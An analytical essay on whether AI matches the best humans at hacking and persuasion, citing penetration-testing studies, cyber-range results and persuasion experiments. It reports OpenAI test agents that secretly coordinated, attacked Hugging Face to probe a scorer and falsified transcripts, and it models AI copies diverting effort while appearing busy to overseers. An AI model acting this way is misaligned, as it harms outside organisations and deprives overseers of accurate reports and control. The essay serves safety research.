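The best individual is too weak a comparison for some threats. One rough estimate is that a major cyber operation by a state-linked group takes at least 10,000 hours of skilled labour, or about five years' work for one person. The SolarWinds operation of 2019–2020, in which hackers linked to the Russian state reached several American government departments through a software supplier, probably took much more. Technology executives told the Senate that at least a thousand engineers had been involved. They had a reason to exaggerate, because their own companies had been breached, but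 even 200 people working 40-hour weeks for eight weeks would come to 64,000 hours. Both the 200 and the eight weeks are guesses, so the total could be off by a factor of ten or so.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) ranks attackers by their resources. The lowest class is roughly one capable person working for several days with up to $1,000. The middle class is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The top class is about a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The best hacker alive, working alone on a small budget, would still rank near the bottom. A threat model that assumes an AI "as good as the best hacker" could therefore miss attacks that require a team.

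A thousand copies of the AI would match the top class in numbers, but they would still lack a government's legal protection, spies and access built up over decades. Numbers also don't guarantee results. Shulman told Patel that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed something like 50,000 people and "did not develop that much", which he blames on the biotechnology of the time. If he is right, a far smaller group with modern methods might do more, and using the programme's results as a floor would understate the danger. If something else held the programme back, such as bad management, better technology might change less than he expects. So a modeler who uses an organisation as the comparison needs to know what limited it.

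### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes depends on how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run. He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could then run a single copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years,

or about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the number of people employed by Google or Intel (over 1,000 times as many), the American armed forces including reserves (over 100 times) and the world's working-age population (5–10%). A copy needs no sleep, so a year of running is also more than four working years for a person.

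The developer needs enough hardware to run all of the copies at once. The machines used for training could run 300 million copies if training took a year, or 1.2 billion if it took three months. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more machines and find more efficient ways to run, so that their population keeps growing.

Both assumptions come from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computation such an AI would need. Karnofsky picked values suited to an AI that arrives by about 2036. His figure for running the AI is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training it is ten times the report's central estimate of what developers will be able to afford by then. The table shows how the result changes with other values.

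| Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 317,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 |

If human-level AI needs much less training than Karnofsky assumed, it would arrive sooner but with a smaller population. At a thousandth of his training figure, there would be 317,000 copies, far fewer than the number of humans but still, by his own comparison, more than Google's staff. His conclusion that the AI population would be comparable with the world's therefore depends heavily on the training figure, but the claim that a developer could field a workforce larger than almost any organisation's holds even if that figure is a thousand times too high.

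The number of copies of an AI that a developer can run depends on how long each copy reasons. A language model needs about two operations per active parameter to produce each token, a short piece of text. With 100 billion active parameters, 10¹⁴ operations per second would produce some 500 tokens a second, far faster than anyone writes, so a copy working at human speed could need less computation than Karnofsky assumed. But models in 2026 do much better on hard problems when they reason at length first, as Gemini 4 Carbon did on the mathematical questions set by Kelly and colleagues. Long reasoning uses many more tokens, and chips usually run well below their peak speed when they generate text. A developer can therefore run fewer copies at their best than it could if each copy reasoned less. A threat model that assumes both expert skill and a huge population should base the population on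 the computation the AI used when it reached expert level.

### When copies do not add up to an organisation

A hospital employs surgeons, pharmacists and accountants partly because they know different things and make different mistakes. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that *n* copies each estimate some quantity, and that the correlation between any two copies' errors is *c*. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging

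*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. With *c* = 0.3, a thousand copies are worth about 3.3 independent estimators, and a million copies are worth no more. A developer can reduce the correlation by giving copies different instructions or by mixing models, though different companies' models share some blind spots too.

Repeated attempts have the same weakness in politics, where much of the luck comes from circumstances that every attempt shares. For example, a hundred copies of Lyndon Johnson in 1967 would all have faced the same Congress.

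Coordination gets harder as a group grows. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand form almost 500,000. Organisations deal with this by adding managers who pass on summaries, but every summary can lose something important or repeat an error to everyone below. AI copies have some advantages, since they start with the same knowledge and can read each other's notes quickly. They can also organise without being told to, as about 700 OpenAI agents did when they joined an attack in July 2026. A group can also succeed without perfect unity. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men ended up fighting each other.

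Work that has to happen in order is a harder limit. A simple estimate of how long a cyber operation would take an AI is

*T* = *W* ÷ (*N* × *V* × *F*)

where *W* is the labour in human hours, *N* the number of copies, *V* their speed relative to a person, and *F* the share of their effort that goes into the operation. *F* may be small if the copies have to look busy with the work their overseers gave them. For a 10,000-hour operation, 100 copies at five times human speed that can spare 1% of their effort would need 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks.

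This assumes that the copies can divide the work perfectly. For 1,000 copies at the same speed, with nobody watching, so that *F* = 1, the formula gives two hours. Suppose instead that 500 of the 10,000 hours consist of steps that each depend on the one before, and that the operation also requires 1,000 hours of waiting for other people to act. These numbers are invented, but they aren't extreme. The sequential steps take 500 ÷ 5 = 100 hours, the remaining labour takes 9,500 ÷ 5,000 = 1.9 hours, and the waiting still takes 1,000 hours. The total is about 1,102 hours, or six and a half weeks.

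Doubling the number of copies would save less than an hour, while doubling their speed would save about 51 hours because faster thinking also shortens the sequential steps. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten the waiting, though. The SolarWinds attackers were testing code in October 2019, but their victims didn't download the infected update until the following spring. A larger team might have prepared the attack faster, but it still would have had to wait for customers to install the update.

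## Hacking: a skill exercised through a keyboard

The SolarWinds attackers had to wait for their victims, but they could do most of their work from a computer. Hacking is therefore a favourable case for using the best humans as a floor, because an AI with a network connection already has many of the endowments the job requires. Success is easy to check, since a program either runs on the target machine or doesn't. Practice is also easy to arrange, because a developer can make a thousand copies of a practice network, let an AI attack them all overnight and then delete them.

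*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on automated code-breaking, makes a similar case for cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in encryption. It contrasts the field's exact goals and instant feedback with slow experiments in a wet lab, where people handle biological samples.

Some parts of an attack give poorer feedback than others. To attack an organisation, a hacker usually has to find a weakness, use it to get in, move through the network to more valuable machines, stay unnoticed, and achieve an aim such as stealing files. Hackers know at once whether they have got in. It is much harder to tell whether anyone has noticed, because a good defender may watch an intruder for days before acting. It may take years to learn whether the stolen files were worth the risk. Practice should therefore help an AI most with the technical stages, which are also the ones that most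 tests measure.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested AI agents against ten security professionals, each paid $2,000, on a large university's computer science network. The network was in daily use and had about 8,000 machines. The agents and the professionals looked for weaknesses from the same kind of computer, with the same student-level account. The professionals had about ten hours, and the researchers counted only what their own agent, ARTEMIS, found in its first ten.

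ARTEMIS is a program that organises existing language models into a team. One model supervises and assigns tasks, others investigate leads in parallel, and a final step tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Lin and colleagues ran one version entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5 and another on a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical difficulty. Contestants lost difficulty points if they confirmed that a weakness existed without showing what an attacker could do with it.

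| Contestant | Valid reports | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
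| Last professional | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring method, since it also came second when scored on severity alone and third when scored on difficulty alone. The winner had studied the network before the official start, which may have helped.

ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals did. About 82% of the mixed version's reports were valid, against 97% of the professionals'. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Success in hacking is easy to check, but an agent can still wrongly conclude that it has succeeded.

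ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten people found a critical weakness that they could reach through one, while ARTEMIS missed it and reported two smaller problems with the same system. Its reliance on text helped with one old server, whose web page modern browsers couldn't load. The people gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that its main difficulty was recognising weaknesses, because it could usually exploit the ones it recognised. The strongest people were more likely to investigate further after an initial success, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report a finding and move on.

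The software around a model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five of the ten people when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in Codex and none when it ran in a third program. Two other agents refused the task, though ARTEMIS used the same models without any refusals. A poor score may reflect a bad setup, so a threat modeler shouldn't treat it as a ceiling on what the model can do.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. Lin and colleagues emphasise the GPT-5 version, which cost only $18 an hour but beat only half of the people.

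### Why ten recruits are not the world's best

The ten professionals were good at their jobs. One had found serious flaws in software with more than 1.5 million users, and another ran a security testing firm. But the researchers recruited them through word of mouth, online communities and professional organisations, and paid them a flat fee, with no extra pay for winning. The professionals rated their own overall hacking skill between 6 and 8, averaging 7, on a scale where 10 meant a global expert.

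Treating the ten professionals compared with ARTEMIS as a random sample of their profession is generous. On that assumption, and with no other information about ARTEMIS, beating nine of them would put it at about the 83rd percentile, with a 95% range from the 59th to the 98th. In a profession of 10,000 people, the central estimate would leave about 1,700 ahead of it. A larger sample would narrow the range, but it still might not include any of the few dozen people threat modelers mean by "the best hackers".

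### Newer models and codebreaking

The models in that comparison date from 2025. Newer models have done far better on cyber ranges, the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these ranges, a simulated company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI found that a later version completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts.

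AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since gone well beyond that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but AISI doesn't yet know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

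The ranges are easier than real targets because they are small, they have no defenders, and the attacker starts with access to the network. A model that completes one has shown that it can move through a network and reach a goal, but not that it can get in from outside or stay hidden.

Cryptanalysis is a harder test, because the model is compared with every expert who has published in the field. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two new attacks that researchers at Anthropic found with Mythos Preview in July 2026. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affects any system in use.

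In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with human cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack 1024-bit RSA, one for forging signatures and the other for factoring keys (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). RSA is an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and 1024-bit keys are an old, short type. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

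On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect data online. The companies had told the American government and said there was no immediate threat to the public, according to the Associated Press article *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (2026).

These findings are better evidence for the floor than ARTEMIS's second place. Cryptographers had studied RSA and AES for decades without publishing these attacks. But people worked with the AI on the HAWK, AES and RSA results, so those show what people and AI can do together. Intelligence agencies also keep their best work secret, so nobody outside them knows how good the best human work is. And a new attack on an old type of key isn't enough to get anyone into a particular company's network. By late 2026 the floor therefore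 has good support for finding technical weaknesses, and fair support for exploiting them on networks that nobody is defending.

### Help for beginners is a different question

An AI can give beginners dangerous uplift without matching the best hackers. Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised trial, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain. Such a trial can show very little uplift from a highly skilled AI if the participants don't know how to use it.

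AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run such a trial between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone attempted three simulated attacks from beginning to end. Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

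On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. AI helped most on the first questions, which suggests that it mainly gave novices the basic skills, or the motivation, to get started. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that group needed at least three follow-ups.

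A model's refusals will protect less if attackers can download an equally able model and remove its safeguards. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, models that anyone can download were six to ten months behind the best. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI doesn't know whether downloadable models will match the later jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The trial's results soon went out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had eight hours and the help of chatbots. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions to the agent and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In one case,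 a model benefited from progress that a different model had left on the target, so some of the times may understate how long the agent needs.

The later study used newer models and had the AI do the work instead of advising a person. Sperisen and colleagues didn't repeat the trial with novices, so nobody has measured the new uplift, but they expect that anyone able to install the agent could now do what almost no participant could do in 2025. This gives threat modelers a reason to expect more attackers. It is weak evidence about whether AI has matched the best ones, since a challenge that defeats novices may be routine for an expert.

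### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents attacked a real company, though no one had asked them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the tens of thousands of agents it launched isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them took part in the attack on the company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

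The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, because exploiting the flaw they were given could not achieve what the task required. They looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they could produce the correct flags. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the flags the agents already had would have been enough.

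The agents cooperated closely. One acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own scores to gather information for the others. The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, which is evidence that copies can work as an organisation for at least a few days. Large-scale cooperation began on 8 July, the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and activity declined after many agents' runs ended on 12 July.

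OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR also found that agents had falsified, on a small scale, parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This resembles Shulman's scenario, in which an AI tampers with its own servers while its overseers receive reassuring reports. But OpenAI may have missed the attack because its monitoring was weak, regardless of how well the agents could hide it.

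METR's inquiry was also limited. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine an earlier compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The incident shows that AI agents can attack a real company together, but nobody knows how long a first-rate human team would have needed to do the same.

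### What the tests leave out

Many real break-ins start with a deceived employee. Lin and colleagues list tricking users among the usual causes of breaches, but prohibited it in their own study as unsafe. The best human operations can go much further than a misleading email. In a case that came to light in 2024, an attacker had spent about two years earning the trust of a volunteer who maintained xz Utils, a widely used piece of free software.

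Some operations also need people on site. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car full of wireless equipment next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. An AI would have to pay or persuade someone to drive the car. The officers had diplomatic passports, so the Dutch sent them home instead of putting them on trial, but a hired driver would probably not have that protection.

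Tests rarely require much patience either. Lin and colleagues gave people access to the university network for four days, while commercial security tests usually last one or two weeks and state operations can last for years. Some of the weaker agents in their study stopped after less than two hours, and one in under 20 minutes. ARTEMIS kept going for 16 hours by summarising its progress and starting fresh sessions, but that doesn't show that an agent could pursue one plan for a year, through changes of staff and software at the target.

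Stealth may be the most important omission. In the university study, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. AISI's ranges have no penalty for setting off an alarm. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range 60% of the time. If defenders had an independent 2% chance of catching the intruder at each step, and a single catch ended the attack, the success rate would fall to about 31%. With a 5% chance per step, it would fall to about 12%.

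Nobody has published good estimates of these chances for AI agents. The SolarWinds attackers stayed hidden in their victims' networks for most of 2020, which sets a high standard. AI agents have had mixed results against people who were watching. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test and discovered that agents had been taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but warn that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

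Testers also make most of the important decisions for the agent. They choose the target, define success and say when to stop. A state's best hackers, or their superiors, have to judge which networks are worth the risk and when a theft would reveal more than it is worth. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose their own target, but their judgement was poor. They broke into a well-known company to learn about a check that, as far as METR could tell, did not exist.

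## Persuasion in text: AI against champion debaters and canvassers

Shulman applied the floor to politicians, who spend their days changing people's minds. Nobody has tested an AI against a politician. The closest test so far is a set of four experiments from Oxford and AISI, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI models and human experts tried to persuade strangers in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that the AI beat every group of people they recruited, and that it seems to have won by writing more.

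### Rough parity in earlier studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven earlier studies, with 17,422 participants and models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, although results varied considerably between studies. In *This House Debates AI*, the open model Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2% of them according to independent raters, and its average score ranked sixth out of 21.

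AI did better in some studies, but against amateurs. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), the model received demographic information about the person it was debating. Leaving out ties, it was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people to persuade quiz takers to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. The gap was widest, at about ten points, when the answer was wrong. However, Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, unlike the humans.

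Hackenburg and Ibrahim had already pointed out that the human messages in earlier comparisons of political messages came from non-experts on crowdsourcing platforms, whose writing can be poor. Beating a crowd worker is no evidence that an AI matches the best practitioners.

### How the experiments worked

The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, all recruited online and paid about £12 an hour. The first three measured attitudes. Each participant answered three questions, on a scale from 0 to 100, about one of ten stances on British policy. Software then paired the participant at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that talked about something non-political. Afterwards the participant answered the same three questions. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between that persuader's partners and those who had the non-political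 chat, adjusted for participants' initial agreement.

Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants could leave after the second exchange, and they didn't know whether their partner was human.

The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their instructions were to lead with information. That strategy came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight strategies on tens of thousands of people. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving it personal information about the person it was talking to added less than one point.

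On the human side, the researchers tried to give the experts every chance.

| Group | People | Selection | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Representative sample of British crowd workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion contest | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
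| Professional canvassers | 19 | Staff of a fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at a major international competition | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The debaters who came back for a second study | As before, plus about eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

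The debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They voted to choose the ten stances they expected to argue best, and every other group had to argue the same ones. The debaters and the tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging £8 to £10, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

Someone who would have ended the non-political chat at 40 out of 100 would, on average, end at about 48 after talking to a debater and about 53 after talking to the AI. The AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of the 49 participant subgroups that the researchers examined. Its lead was larger among people who initially opposed the stance, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move.

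The canvassers did no better than the amateurs who had won the tournament. They may be used to talking, and this task required typing.

Coaching made the debaters only about one point more persuasive, a gain that could easily be chance. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see both how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. The 4.6 and 4.1 in the table come from different analyses, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of coaching. In comparisons within the same study, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

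### Did any one person match the AI?

An average can hide a star, so it matters whether any single debater did as well as the AI.

Ranking the debaters by their average effect is an unreliable way to find the best ones, because each held only about 18 conversations. Suppose that people's final answers scatter by 20 points (an invented figure) around their predicted values. An average over 18 conversations would then typically be off by nearly five points. Even if all 56 debaters were equally good, the luckiest would appear about 11 points better than the rest, and so better than the AI.

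Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted the estimates for chance by pulling each person's result toward the average for their group. They had 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters counted twice. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in this analysis. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the usual 5% level. About 16 would have been above it by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

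The adjustment lowers the estimate for an exceptional persuader as well as for people who were just lucky. But the people within each group seem to have differed very little. Across the groups, the spread in true persuasiveness was about 0.7 points, and among the debaters the model detected no spread. Perhaps no one is exceptionally persuasive in a 14-minute text chat. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve with a spread of 0.7, the best of a thousand such debaters would be about 2.3 points better than the average one, at 10.6, which is still short of the AI.

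### Winning by volume

In the first study, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers added a version of the AI that had to write at a debater's length and speed.

Delaying the replies was simple, but the models kept to word limits only loosely. So the researchers reset the limit each day. If *E* is the target length, *M* a model's average so far and *p* the share of conversations already collected, the next day's limit was

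(*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

For example, if the target was 51 words and a model had averaged 56 over the first 40% of conversations, its limit would then be about 48. By the end, the slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply.

The slowed AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% range from −1.7 to +1.6, while the unrestricted AI in the same study was 4.2 points ahead of the slowed one. Participants' ratings of how strong the slowed AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much, and people found it more human.

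Hackenburg and colleagues think that the number of factual claims explains most of this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have worked too. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt that their partner had lied. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

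Liu and colleagues had suggested that AI persuades by expressing more conviction. In the later experiments, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and adjusting for the use of emphatic words didn't reduce its lead.

The number of claims can't fully explain the results, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to about four and a half. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the researchers' analysis assumes, the slowed AI should have won by three or four points. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something else in their messages made up the difference. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

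Measured against the floor, current models write persuasive messages about as well as champion debaters and can write far more in the same time. Whether that speed counts as skill or as a separate advantage matters little for text chats, where the AI wins either way, but it matters in other settings. In a timed debate or a short letter, both sides get the same number of words, and the evidence points to a tie. When the task is to chat with a million people, the AI's advantage is much larger than five points, because a developer can run as many conversations as its computers can handle, while a canvasser at £140 an hour can manage a handful a day.

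The human persuaders also faced limits that real campaigners don't. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign could give its staff a file of prepared answers. Nobody has tested how much of the AI's lead would remain if the human persuaders had one.

### Donations, and opinions months later

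The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

Compared with people who'd had a non-political chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's 14.7 pence lead over canvassers is proportionally much larger than its lead on attitudes. More people gave, and those who did gave larger amounts.

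The donations in this experiment were fractions of a pound, while AppcoUK's real donors gave about £36 each over those years. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, that such small sums may tell us little about real donations. The researchers didn't run a slowed AI in this experiment either, so the volume of text may or may not explain the result.

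The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people answered the attitude questions, usually about ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

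This follow-up wasn't preregistered, unlike the main experiments, but the decay is believable. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A hostile AI that needed the public to hold some opinion on a particular day would have to talk to people shortly before that day, or keep talking to them. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Claude became less persuasive with repetition in the quiz experiment, but it was misleading people about half the time, and they could notice that.

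### How much room there is above trained humans

If the best human persuaders are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve, an AI that matches them is nearly as persuasive as possible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued something like this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They wrote that outcomes in many fields are partly random, so there is an "irreducible error" that no amount of ability removes, and "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their self-interest.

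*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply that quotes these passages, calls both predictions baseless and says evidence is already falsifying them. It argues that a human limit can look like a natural one. People had got stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein shapes before AlphaFold reached about 90%. On persuasion, it relies on the finding that GPT-4 with personal data usually beat its human opponents. But those opponents were untrained, and the debates didn't ask anyone to act against their interests.

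The experiments with debaters are a much better test, and they count against the idea that trained people had reached a limit in text conversations. The debaters prepared for weeks, and the AI still moved people's opinions by about four points more than they did. These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their self-interest. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity. They reasoned that people often donate voluntarily, and a £1 donation is an even weaker test for the same reason.

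The results from the slowed AI also give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor and to the Nintil essayist. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines win easily where speed is what limits people, as in chess. Once the researchers removed the AI's advantages in speed and length, it was no better than a well-prepared human. The Nintil essayist doubted that astonishing new persuasion techniques remained to be discovered, and nothing in these conversations looks like one. The AI gave people a lot of facts, some of them false.

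Later systems won't necessarily hit a ceiling at the same place. The slowed AI used models that nobody had trained specifically to persuade in 50 words. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model score a dozen or more possible replies at each turn and send the most promising one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, but only about 0.6 to that of the leading closed ones. They also estimated that ten times as much computation in training would add about 1.6 points. At that rate, a larger model would gain something over the best humans, but not a lead like a chess program's over a grandmaster.

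### Getting people to listen

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation and was paid for it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part because getting someone's attention is harder.

Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that one campaign in the American midterm elections of November 2026 used chatbots to text voters and got a reply from only 1.7% of them. If every voter who replied had moved by 12.9 points, as in the experiments, the average shift across the whole list would be about 0.2 points. That could still decide a very close race, and it may be cheap. Simon cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods.

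Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertisements, measured by spending, and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because an advertisement isn't a conversation and a party can do badly for many other reasons.

Linch gives such signs more weight than the experiments, and guesses that AI persuasion is somewhere between the median person and the median professional. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and founding ideologies. "Peak human" ability is a separate tier above the professionals, with Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai as Linch's examples in diplomacy. People who use the best humans as a floor usually have that tier in mind, and a champion debater isn't obviously in it. Debaters train to persuade judges who know the rules, and canvassers train to persuade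 people in the street.

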